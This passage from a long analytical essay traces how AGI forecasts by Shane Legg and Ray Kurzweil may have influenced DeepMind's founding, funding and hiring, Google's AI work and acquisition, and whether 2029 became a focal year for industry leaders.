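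Mallaby's shorter version leaves out how the two men met. According to *Book Review*, the blogger millicosm's summary of Mallaby's book, Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky then introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel. This account fits the shorter version, but the details deserve some caution because it is a second-hand report of a book about events sixteen years earlier.

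If Millicosm's account is right, Legg's forecast may have helped to raise the money even if nobody mentioned 2028 to Thiel. Millicosm describes Legg as Hassabis's link to a circle that included Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Legg's PhD supervisor, Marcus Hutter. Legg's belief that AGI was coming within his working life gave him a reason to spend time with these people, and they knew Thiel, who was rich and might fund the work. Hassabis had already tried venture capitalists in Britain, but he recalled at Stanford that there weren't very many and that they were "quite confused" by the pitch.

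Legg's date was necessary for the funding only if Legg would not have joined this circle without it, Hassabis would not have reached Thiel without Legg, and nobody else would have invested if Thiel had not. If each of these three conditions has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The 70% is invented, but it shows how a chain of plausible steps can still leave less than even odds that the date was necessary. Mallaby supports the last step, saying that Hassabis had no plan B and that no one else was crazy enough to invest. The first step is less certain, because Legg was already interested in AGI for its own sake.

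### What the investors were buying

An investor can fund a company because of its forecast date, its idea or its people, and each reason should lead to different behaviour. An investor persuaded by the date should ask when the product will arrive and become keener as the evidence for that date improves.

Legg's forecast of AGI by about 2028 was a fairly poor selling point and would have given most investors a reason to turn DeepMind down. It was bold by the standards of AI researchers but very slow for venture capitalists, who generally want their money back within about ten years. Mallaby says that DeepMind's first product was clearly more than a decade away.

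The low price doesn't tell us whether Thiel believed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that he accepted even odds of AGI by 2028, gave DeepMind a 1% chance of being the company to build it, and thought such a company would be worth $1 trillion. Half of that company is $500 billion, and half a percent of $500 billion is $2.5 billion. The money would be eighteen years away, so discount it at a punishing 30% a year:

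$2.5 billion / 1.3^18 ≈ $22 million

That is eleven times what he paid, before counting anything else DeepMind might sell. Thiel could therefore have thought success about eleven times less likely and still expected to break even, so he could have taken the deal while nearly sure that Legg and Hassabis would fail. Because no one else was bidding, he did not need to pay more.

The date matters in a calculation like this. If AGI comes in 2038 instead, the same stake is worth only about $1.6 million and the deal is slightly bad. But the published accounts of the pitch don't suggest that Thiel reasoned this way. In Mallaby's account, a conversation about chess got Hassabis the chance to pitch. Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because it was contrarian, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book. So he seems to have invested because he found Hassabis remarkable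 and the idea was unfashionable.

Thiel's later behaviour points the same way. By late 2012 he had declined to invest further, because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. That was the year of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto that persuaded many people that neural networks worked and set off a race to hire anyone who understood them. Salaries rose, and DeepMind needed more money while its field was becoming respectable. This makes the second reason less odd than it sounds for an AI start-up in 2012, though the LessWrong reviewer finds it bizarre.

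Thiel moved away from AI as the crowd moved towards it, which makes him a hermit in Palacio-Vera's terms. An investor who believed Legg's date should have welcomed AlexNet, because the technology was improving and the date was two years closer. A higher price might still have put such an investor off, but popularity alone would not. Thiel behaved more like a contrarian investor, who makes money when everyone else is wrong and has less opportunity as other people come to agree. His case suggests that a spreading belief in AGI can drive away some of the earliest backers even as it brings in many more.

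At the CFR event, Mallaby gave another reason. Thiel's partners wanted to know where the product was, and Hassabis would reply by asking how they could ask that about the biggest invention in the history of humanity. The two explanations are compatible, since Thiel and his partners may have had different worries. Either way, an eighteen-year forecast did not help answer the firm's question about what there would be to sell in the meantime.

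Elon Musk also invested. Legg wrote in his 2014 summary that "a number of famous technology entrepreneurs" had funded the company, but he named only Thiel and Musk. Musk and Hassabis met because Thiel was backing both. According to Mallaby, Musk explained that his plan to settle Mars would give humanity a refuge if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too.

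Musk was responding to a danger and to the thought that somebody else was in charge of it. A forecast probably contributed, because few people would worry so much about a machine due in 2300. But any other date within Musk's lifetime would have worked as well as 2028.

### What Hassabis would have done anyway

Legg's date is least likely to have shaped the company's goal, because Hassabis had wanted to build AI since he was a teenager, some fifteen years before he met Legg. He read about Alan Turing and Richard Feynman, read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and came to think of AI as the tool that would let scientists answer the big questions in every field. At about sixteen he wrote the software for Theme Park, a game that sold more than five million copies. His boss offered him over a million dollars in today's money to stay instead of going to university. Mallaby says he turned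 it down because he preferred computer science.

Hassabis then spent years on earlier attempts at the same goal. His first company, Elixir, tried to put characters with ambitious AI into computer games, but it folded. He took a PhD in neuroscience partly to find ideas for algorithms. He told the Stanford audience that if DeepMind had not worked out, he would have found some way to do this "in academia or wherever". His career before 2010 supports that claim, though he made it after winning a Nobel Prize.

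Hassabis was not a believer in the way Legg was, either. The LessWrong review quotes Mallaby's verdict that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Millicosm goes further, arguing that Hassabis never acted as if the singularity were near, since he would otherwise have put more effort into AI that writes code and less into quantum chemistry. That criticism is about DeepMind's later choices, and it assumes that anyone who expected AGI soon would agree on the shortest route. But just after hearing Legg's number from Patel, Hassabis told him that he had no "prescribed specific numbers" for when AGI would arrive, because surprises could easily move the date.

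So for the goal, the counterfactual is fairly clear. Take away Legg's date and Hassabis still tries to build AGI.

The company's founding is harder to explain without Legg's date. A wish to build AGI someday doesn't explain why the founders started in 2010, or why they started a company rather than a university laboratory. Without a company, Thiel would have had nothing to fund and Google nothing to buy, and Hassabis might have spent the 2010s publishing papers with a few students. Hassabis has said that they began when "we felt that we were ready to make fast progress", and by then the group included Legg.

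Legg's reasoning could have contributed to that feeling. In 2009 he thought the hardware was already good enough. If so, the remaining task was to find the algorithms, and a small team could start on that with a couple of million dollars. A founder who accepted this argument had a reason to start right away, while one who expected the hardware to arrive in 2040 would have been wise to wait or stay in academia.

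There are other quite good explanations for the company's founding. Hassabis had already started a company in Britain in the late 1990s, when hardly anyone there did. Academic life was also uncomfortable for people with his ambitions, while a private company could put AGI at the top of its business plan. In the comments on his December 2009 post, Legg told a reader that most of the AGI researchers he knew didn't mention AGI in their papers, "for fear of being labelled a crank".

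Hassabis also had a reason to hurry that didn't depend on any particular year. According to the LessWrong review, he thought AI would be safest if a single group built it, and he imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build it. That plan only works if the group starts before its rivals, whether AGI is due in 2028 or 2048.

If Hassabis did time the company by Legg's forecast, he wasn't very sure of it. DeepMind's first challenge was to teach a program to play old Atari games from about 20,000 raw pixels. They began with Pong, the simplest, without giving the program the ball's position or speed. For months (Hassabis can't remember whether it was two or six) the program lost every game 21–0. The founders were paying themselves nothing and the money was running out. Hassabis began to think they might be 10 or even 20 years too early. Then the program won a point,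 possibly by luck, then many more, and eventually whole games.

Those doubts suggest that Hassabis held Legg's forecast loosely and judged the timing by experimental results. If DeepMind was 20 years too early, the right time to start was about 2030, and a 20-year project would end in about 2050. A few bad months at Pong should not have moved him that far if he had been firmly committed to Legg's dates. But his worry about starting too early also suggests that timing, which a forecast is supposed to settle, mattered to him.

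We can therefore only guess how much earlier DeepMind began because of Legg's date. Without it, a delay of one to three years seems more plausible than a delay of a decade, because Hassabis had finished his PhD, knew how to start a company and was looking for a way to build AGI. But even a short delay could have changed who funded the company. The founders went looking for money two years before AlexNet, when AI was still unpopular, which appealed to Thiel. In 2013 they would have had more investors to choose from and faced more competition for staff, and Thiel might not have invested.

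### Who joined

Legg also used his timelines in hiring. He told TIME that he would often talk to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it might bring, to "see how they react to it". Many found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted people comfortable thinking about things well beyond the current state of the art. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, took the job even though she says her conversations with him left her worried about her children's future.

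The forecast's clearest effect inside the company was in hiring, where it served as a test of applicants' temperament. The test didn't require anyone to accept 2028. An applicant who expected AGI in 2060 could still do well in the conversation, as long as she didn't laugh at the earlier date.

Legg's date was only one of the things that drew people to the company. Suleyman was an old friend of Hassabis. So was David Silver, who had studied with Hassabis at Cambridge and worked at Elixir. The two had been talking about building a program to play the board game Go since they were undergraduates. Silver was an expert in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and he did more than most to make the Atari work succeed. His history with Hassabis explains why he joined better than Legg's curve of supercomputer speeds does. Hutter is the recruit who most clearly came through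 Legg, and he didn't arrive until 2019.

The hiring conversations also didn't fill DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI, with people who were passionate about it. By 2023 Legg had started an internal community for those who were, and about 600 people had joined, roughly a quarter of the staff. Some of the others surely cared about AGI but didn't want another messaging channel.

However, if a company even mildly prefers applicants who take short timelines seriously, its staff will find those timelines more plausible than other researchers do. Some of their later agreement that AGI is close then comes from how Legg chose them. Outsiders may mistake similar dates from dozens of experts at a leading laboratory for dozens of independent opinions. In 2009, Legg said that the people he knew who shared his estimates were quite likely a biased sample, and he could later enlarge that sample by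 hiring.

Founding DeepMind did not change Legg's forecast. He kept the same distribution at the end of 2010 and again at the end of 2011, when he added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. If he had thought his company would noticeably speed up progress, he should have made his dates earlier. Perhaps he had already allowed for people like himself acting on forecasts like his. Or he may have thought one small London company, still short of money, wouldn't make much difference.

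## What did Kurzweil's forecast change at Google?

Kurzweil took his forecast to Google, which had plenty of money. In July 2012 he met Larry Page, its co-founder and chief executive, to discuss his forthcoming book *How to Create a Mind*, which explains how he thinks the brain works and how to build a machine that works in a similar way. He planned to start a company to develop these ideas, but Page persuaded him to develop them at Google instead. He started there as a director of engineering on 17 December, according to Butler's *Google Hires Ray Kurzweil as Director of Engineering*, a trade press report. In an interview the following year, he said he had the resources for the first time.

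The job clearly changed what Kurzweil could do, but his effect on Google is harder to show. The forecast passes the four-link test only if it persuaded Page or his colleagues to do something that brought AGI closer and that they wouldn't have done anyway.

Kurzweil treated forecasting and engineering as parts of the same job. He announced his new job in *I’m happy to share that I’m joining Google*, which his website, Writings by Ray Kurzweil, reposted in 2023. He recalled predicting in 1999 that self-driving cars and phones that could answer questions would arrive within about a decade, which people had called unrealistic. Google had since demonstrated the cars, and people were asking their Android phones questions. Now he wanted to help "turn the next decade's 'unrealistic' visions into reality". Because Kurzweil hadn't built Google's cars, they were a fairly good test of his foresight,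 and a better one than anything he went on to build himself would be.

### Was Google already convinced?

Google was working on AI before Kurzweil arrived. Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, co-founded the Google Brain team in 2011 to make "progress towards intelligent machines", as he puts it on his Google Research staff page, *Jeffrey Dean*. The team began at X, Google's lab for speculative projects, and moved into the main company in 2012, according to X's *Brain*. In June that year, a month before Kurzweil and Page met, newspapers reported that a Brain neural network running on 16,000 processors had learned to recognise cats from YouTube images.

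Before it hired Kurzweil, Google also funded Singularity University, a teaching organisation he had co-founded. Butler mentions this as the reason people already knew of his affinity with Google, but gives no amount, so the funding could have been a serious commitment or a token one.

This history makes it unlikely that hiring Kurzweil turned Google toward AI. As chief executive, Page would hardly have given a senior engineering job to the man best known for predicting human-level AI by 2029 if he had thought it was centuries away. The hire is therefore better evidence of Page's existing beliefs than of Kurzweil's influence on him.

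The forecast may still have influenced Page, who could have absorbed it long before he met Kurzweil in 2012. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had been out for thirteen years, and the funding of Singularity University shows that somebody at Google had noticed Kurzweil's ideas. That funding is therefore evidence both that the belief came before the hire and that Kurzweil may have helped create it. To tell whether he did, we would need to know what Page thought before he first came across Kurzweil's work, and why.

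Google's hiring and acquisitions after Kurzweil arrived also don't settle whether his forecast influenced the company. In March 2013 it hired Geoffrey Hinton and bought his small company, and ten months later it bought DeepMind. Hinton's laboratory had produced AlexNet, and other companies were after the same people, so Google had a good reason to buy neural network expertise in 2013 whether or not Kurzweil worked there.

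### What his group built

Kurzweil's group worked on getting computers to understand language. Its best-documented product is a version of Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers to an email. The group didn't invent the feature. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) describes how Bálint Miklós of the Gmail team asked a machine-learning researcher whether such a feature was possible. The researcher replied that they shouldn't get their hopes up, because it sounded too much like passing the Turing test, but an engineer, Anjuli Kannan, took it on.

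Her system used two recurrent neural networks, which handle text one word at a time. The first read the email and compressed it into a list of numbers, and the second wrote a reply from that list. An early prototype answered "I love you" to almost anything, because the phrase is common enough to be a safe guess. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), which does not list Kurzweil as an author, reports that by 2016 the finished system was helping with 10% of all mobile replies in Inbox, an email app that Google ran alongside Gmail.

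His team then rebuilt the system to run more cheaply. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, a paper on which Kurzweil is the last author, replaced the recurrent networks with a method that doesn't write anything. It picks from a fixed list of common replies:

1. The system breaks the email x into n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. Each n-gram has its own vector (a list of numbers learned in training), and the system adds these vectors together.
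2. A neural network turns the total into a single vector, h(x). A second network does the same for each possible reply y, giving h(y).
3. The score S(x, y) is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results.
4. The system takes the replies with the highest scores, removes near-duplicates and shows about three.

The second step saves computation because h(y) doesn't depend on the email, so Google could compute it in advance for every reply on the list. When an email arrived, the system only had to compute h(x) and search for the best matches.

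To train the networks, the team took a batch of K emails with their real replies and made the system pick out the right reply to each email, using the other replies in the batch as wrong answers. The probability it gave to the right one was

P(y | x) ≈ exp(S(x, y)) / [exp(S(x, y₁)) + … + exp(S(x, y_K))]

and training pushed this as high as possible. The method had the opposite fault to the "I love you" prototype. Common replies kept turning up as wrong answers, so the system learned to avoid them. Asked whether someone had managed to print a document, it preferred "I have printed it" to "Yes, I did", which people are more likely to choose. The team corrected for this by adding a bonus for replies that are common in general.

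The new version matched the quality of the recurrent one with a small fraction of the computation. In May 2017, Google announced that it was rolling out the new version to more than a billion Gmail mobile users, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Google rolls out new ‘smart reply’ machine-learning email software* (2017).

In *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, Strope and Kurzweil (2017) presented the system as inspired by how humans understand language. In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil describes the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a hierarchy of similar modules, each of which learns to recognise a sequence of patterns from the modules below it. Henderson and colleagues cite this theory to explain why they didn't need recurrent networks. They reason that each module can be simple and fast if the hierarchy handles relationships between distant words.

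They also tested how much word order a simple module would lose by adding up a sentence's n-gram vectors, which discards the order of the n-grams. They trained a small network to rebuild the sentence from the sum, and its perplexity was about 1.2. Its uncertainty at each word was therefore equivalent to a choice between about 1.2 equally likely options, out of a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands, which showed that the sum had kept most of the word order.

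The hierarchy in the email system had only two layers, however. The first made separate predictions from the email's body and subject line, and the second combined them. Henderson and colleagues took this arrangement from an earlier machine-learning paper whose first author was Al-Rfou, and they note that their scoring method resembles an existing one for matching searches to documents. A team that had never heard of Kurzweil's theory could therefore have built much the same system.

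Kurzweil's team could not have done this as easily outside Google. It trained its networks on anonymised Gmail messages and tested the results on live users, and a start-up of his own would have had neither. He was probably right about the value of Google's resources, but the team used them to make a useful email feature run with less computation, which can't have brought AGI much closer.

### The transformer and Gemini

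Kurzweil's group would matter far more to his forecast if its work had contributed to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Eight researchers at Google published the design in June 2017, a month after the new Smart Reply came out. According to NVIDIA's report from an event with most of the eight, they wanted to overcome the limitations of recurrent networks. Kurzweil's team had also been trying to move away from those networks.

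The two groups solved the problem differently. Smart Reply added up n-grams and compared whole messages. The transformer uses self-attention, in which each word's representation draws on all the other words, weighted by relevance. Jakob Uszkoreit had been promoting self-attention inside Google and published early experiments with colleagues in 2016. Both teams disliked recurrent networks, but that is weak evidence that one influenced the other, since many people who had to pay for the computing disliked them too.

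Llion Jones, one of the transformer paper's eight authors, worked for Kurzweil and regularly met him one-to-one, according to a 2018 profile in the North Wales Chronicle. Jones was working on question answering, which means getting a computer to read a text well enough to answer questions about it.

Jones had been at Google since 2012, but the profile doesn't give the year he started working for Kurzweil, so he may have joined the group after the transformer was finished. Even if he joined earlier, that would only show that one of the transformer team's eight members worked for Kurzweil. The transformer's influence on Kurzweil's colleagues is clearer. ML Anthology's *Jones, Llion* lists a 2019 paper on language models built from self-attention, which Jones wrote with Al-Rfou and others.

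Google Research's page *Noam Shazeer* lists Kurzweil as one of dozens of authors on the 2022 paper about LaMDA, a family of Google language models for conversation. With so many authors, the listing is little evidence of what he contributed. In a review of its work up to 2022, Google Research named sequence-to-sequence learning and the transformer among the important advances behind language models. The first Smart Reply, which Kurzweil's team replaced, used sequence-to-sequence learning.

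The connection to Gemini, Google's current family of models, is even weaker. Kurzweil co-wrote the LaMDA paper with Shazeer, who had also co-written the transformer paper and later became one of Gemini's technical leads. This shared authorship isn't evidence that Kurzweil's research contributed to Gemini, let alone that his forecast did.

### The value of his name

Kurzweil may have influenced Google more through his reputation than through his research. The press presented him as a futurist. TechRadar's *Futurist Raymond Kurzweil joins Google* discussed his writing about the singularity. Butler mentioned his prediction of human-machine hybrids by the end of the 2020s and concluded that Google's dreams of artificial intelligence might not be far off. Her readers could easily have taken the hire as Google's endorsement of his dates, though Google had hired him to work on machine learning and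 language processing.

At Google, Kurzweil's ambitions affected how at least one engineer described his own work. Jones told the North Wales Chronicle that he was "at the forefront of an effort to reverse engineer" the human mind, which is almost word for word Kurzweil's 1999 plan. A colleague doing similar work under another manager might have described it as improving search.

Kurzweil's presence at Google could have made it easier for others to talk about human-level AI. Legg had said in 2009 that researchers kept AGI out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks, and a director of engineering who had published a date for it might have made that fear seem somewhat unfounded. But Kurzweil also predicts that medicine will soon hold off death, and some engineers may have preferred not to be associated with him. His presence could therefore have encouraged or discouraged such talk, and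 the effect would be very hard to measure.

If Kurzweil's presence did spread a belief in imminent AGI, Google's top leadership still didn't firmly hold it by 2017, more than four years after he joined. *Book review*, the LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes tension around that year between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page as Google's chief executive. The reviewer thinks Pichai comes across as a bit short-sighted about AI's potential, and says Google's founders understood AI's future better but weren't active enough in the company to make up for it.

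The word "singularity" did eventually reach Google's leadership. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* quotes a memo to staff in which Pichai says Hassabis has described us as "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Kurzweil did more than anyone to make the word famous, but he didn't coin it, and Hassabis hardly needed to get it from him. By then Hassabis had worked for sixteen years with Legg, who was giving talks on the singularity in 2009.

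### Why Google bought DeepMind

Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 probably did more for AI than anything Kurzweil's group built. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) puts the price at about $500 million, while ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) puts it at $650 million. Either figure is more than a hundred times the value implied by Thiel's first investment.

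Hassabis told Fortune that Page drove the deal. According to *Book review*, Musk bragged to Page about his own stake in DeepMind, which may have unintentionally helped prompt Google's interest. By then DeepMind could also show a buyer its Atari program, which must have made the company look less risky than it had in 2010. But Hassabis didn't mention the program when he explained the sale to Fortune, so it's hard to say how much it mattered.

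DeepMind's reasons for selling are better documented. The company was short of money, Thiel had stopped investing, and Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising. He wasn't enthusiastic about joining Google, but its rivals appealed to him less. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis talked to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and turned him down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but it was doubtful that he could raise enough to run it without Thiel's backing.

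Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google mainly for the computing power. He told Fortune that the founders knew they were "sort of underselling", but that Google's enormous computing resources would speed up their progress towards AGI. Legg had written in 2009 that computing power was unlikely to be the issue any more, but four years later his company gave up its independence and a higher price to get more of it. The founders had evidently found that good algorithms still needed a lot of hardware.

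Neither Hassabis's account nor the LessWrong review links Kurzweil or his date to the purchase. That isn't conclusive, because both tell the story mainly from DeepMind's side, and Hassabis wouldn't necessarily have known who had been talking to Page. The best argument for some influence is that Hassabis wanted a buyer who thought AI mattered more than other technologies, a test that Zuckerberg failed and Page evidently passed. If a year with Kurzweil at Google had strengthened Page's conviction, Kurzweil could have helped the deal along without taking part in it. But Page had already let Brain grow for two years, and Musk's boast, the rush for talent after AlexNet and a rival bid from Facebook explain Page's interest quite well without Kurzweil.

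The sale also alarmed Musk enough that he joined Sam Altman to found a competitor, OpenAI, in December 2015, so that Google would not have AI to itself. Fear that Google would control AGI better explains the founding than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to which Hassabis gives some of the credit. He says OpenAI's founders watched its famous match and then wanted "a piece of that action". They may well have, but the match took place in March 2016, after OpenAI was founded. The fear of Google's control depended on thinking AGI was possible fairly soon, though not on any particular year.

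Kurzweil's forecast may also have influenced Google through DeepMind, which Google later bought. Legg told Patel that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had convinced him, and his conviction played some part in the founding of DeepMind. If so, Kurzweil's largest effect on Google came from his 1999 book, through a reader who never worked for him. Each step in this account is uncertain, and Google's purchase made less difference than it seems, because DeepMind could have taken Facebook's money instead, and Legg and Hassabis would have gone on trying to build AGI there.

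## How did 2029 become a year the industry plans around?

In 1999, many experts thought Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI around 2029 was far too optimistic. He still held to it in September 2026, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report. By then, the heads of several large AI companies were predicting dates close to his.

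Elon Musk also named 2029, writing on Twitter at the end of May 2022 that it "feels like a pivotal year" and that he would "be surprised if we don't have AGI by then". The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) gives the full post, in which he also hoped for people on Mars by then. He gave no reason for choosing that year.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of current AI methods, offered to bet $100,000 against him. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, predicted that in 2029 AI would still not be able to:

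- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these, and Marcus later clarified that a single system had to do all three. Other people added their own money. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the wager alongside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor.

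Musk had not replied a week later. We can't infer much about what he believed from his silence. Someone who would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029 should want an even-money bet on it, but Musk had not defined AGI, Marcus's terms were strict, and $500,000 was a trivial sum to Musk.

He dropped the 2029 date within two years. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that he had moved his AGI forecast up to 2025. As 2025 ended without AGI, he changed it to 2026, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) noted that he had predicted AGI by 2025 the year before.

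Jensen Huang's forecast was about passing tests, which is narrower than people tend to remember. In March 2024 he told an economic forum at Stanford that if someone made a list of every test they could imagine, "I'm guessing in five years time, we'll do well on every single one" (Nellis, 2024, *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*). He said AGI might be much further away by other definitions, because scientists still disagree about how the mind works and engineers need a defined goal. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, an account by the host institute, SIEPR, also describes a prediction about tests, from bar exams to specialised medical licensing. Listing Huang as forecasting AGI in 2029 adds his five years to 2024 but omits his definition.

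Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI have moved the most in the past year. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces most of the changes.

| When | Hassabis's estimate | Years it points to |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years away | 2030–2035 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years away | 2028–2029 |

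The May figure comes from his Stanford conversation, quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. That month he also told a reporter that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. The October figure comes from a Wall Street Journal Magazine profile, republished as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, in which he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer". His estimates clearly moved earlier, but the exact sequence is less certain because Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that other outlets give longer estimates from early 2026.

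In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. It reported the change alongside a series of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, which may have prompted Legg to raise his estimate. Not all of those results had passed independent checks.

Hassabis and Legg have been forecasting different things, although they now seem to agree on 2028 or so. Legg's odds are for minimal AGI, while Hassabis means the full range of human cognition. Free Press Journal describes a test Hassabis has proposed, in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Few people could pass that test, so Hassabis's forecast is much bolder than Legg's.

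### Forecasts, targets and schedules

These statements are all forecasts, and none commits a company to do anything in a particular year. OpenAI's best-known date, by contrast, is a target that the company can assign staff and computers to. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal it restated in September 2026 in a post called "Research acceleration".

An automated AI researcher also isn't necessarily AGI, since it could run experiments on language models but be very bad at most other jobs. But if it worked well, it might shorten the time needed to reach AGI, so a company that took the target seriously would have some reason to expect AGI soon after 2028.

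Financing schedules can make 2029 or 2030 look more significant than they are. If a company takes out a five-year loan in 2025 to build a data centre, the loan ends in 2030 regardless of when, or whether, the company expects AGI, because lenders commonly offer five-year terms. The end date would be evidence about AGI only if the loan's terms depended on AGI, for example if the company could repay the loan only by selling a service that today's AI can't provide.

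Companies make some plans because they think AGI is near. In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched an institute to study what should happen after AGI arrives, from safety to giving everyone a stake in the resulting growth. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the company thinks AGI is close. That view doesn't specify a year, and the institute could do the same work whether AGI came in 2028 or 2034. Public evidence that the industry plans around 2029 in particular is weak, but there is much better evidence that some of its leaders expect AGI within a few years and have begun to prepare for it.

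### How far the agreement extends

Forecasts from outside the companies are later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. The experts' median year for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. A separate group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 2047.

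The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it leaves out some of their doubt. Their median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%, and half of that gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. (This is rough, because multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't give exactly the median of their product.) But the institute set a high bar by requiring the system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Hassabis might accept that bar, but Legg's minimal AGI would fall well short of it.

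Forecasters on the website Metaculus give dates closer to the companies' dates. In July 2026, their median for the first general AI system was October 2032. Their median for "weakly general AI", which has an easier standard, was August 2028. A journalist could therefore cite Metaculus for a date before or after 2029, depending on the question.

### What would make 2029 a focal year?

People can settle on the same choice without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two of them couldn't communicate. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Many other places would have worked, but each person expected the other to think of the station and to expect the same of them. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. Similarly, a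 focal year is one that people converge on because they expect others to use it, whatever the evidence for it.

Companies that depend on one another have a stronger reason than forecasters to settle on the same date. Like two people trying to meet, they gain when their choices match. A forecaster gains mainly by being right, and agreeing with other forecasters only protects against embarrassment. At the Stanford forum, someone asked Huang how many more chip factories AI would need. Factories take years to build, so their owners have to guess when customers will want the chips, which depends partly on when those customers expect AGI. An owner who privately expected AGI in 2040 might still build for 2029 if customers were going to order chips for that year.

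Kurzweil's date of 2029 is a natural candidate for a focal year because it is precise and he has repeated it for so long. But 2030 is the obvious rival because round numbers stand out, much as noon did for Schelling's subjects, who chose it over times like 11:40. A focal year should also be hard to leave, since anyone who moves alone loses the benefit of naming the same year as others. Yet Musk left 2029 easily, and Hassabis moved to it from later dates and soon included 2028 as well, so neither acted as though he needed to match everyone else.

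### Did they copy Kurzweil?

If people were repeating Kurzweil, we would expect them to name 2029 more often than 2028 or 2030, stick to it when the evidence changes, and sometimes cite him. Of the executives' statements above, only Musk's 2022 post names 2029 as the main date. A reader of Marcus's newsletter said at the time that Musk was only reiterating Kurzweil, which is plausible but is one reader's opinion. Kelly's offer to put the two wagers side by side shows that people connected the dates, but it doesn't show that Musk got his from Kurzweil.

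Another reader, commenting on Marcus's open letter, insisted that AGI would "definitely occur by 2029", but not through the deep learning methods that most AI companies use. He probably didn't get the year from those companies' progress, but he may have got it from the letter, which was about 2029.

Kurzweil's influence on DeepMind is easier to trace, because Legg read his book and later co-founded the company with Hassabis. But Hassabis's estimates have changed by several years since December 2025 while Kurzweil's has stayed the same, so copying Kurzweil can't explain those changes.

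### Reading the same trends

Hassabis told Axios that his shorter estimate reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He pointed to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with several steps. A forecast based on an independent reading of progress should change in this way when new results arrive.

Fast growth also makes dates cluster without any copying. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, says that effective compute for AI has grown at least tenfold a year over the past decade. Effective compute here means computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose AGI needs R times as much of it as developers have now, and it grows by a factor of g each year. The wait in years is

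log R / log g

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, someone who thinks AGI needs a thousand times more of it would expect AGI in three years, and someone who thinks it needs a million times more would expect it in six. Their dates differ by only three years even though their estimates of the compute required differ by a factor of a thousand. If growth came only from cheaper hardware, which Genewein puts at about 1.5 times a year, the same two people would expect AGI in 17 and 34 years. So people whose forecasts fall around 2030 may still disagree enormously about how hard the problem is.

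Musk reasoned from a similar curve in 2024. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, quotes him saying that AI computing hardware was growing about tenfold every nine months or so. In April 2026 Hassabis, too, named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026).

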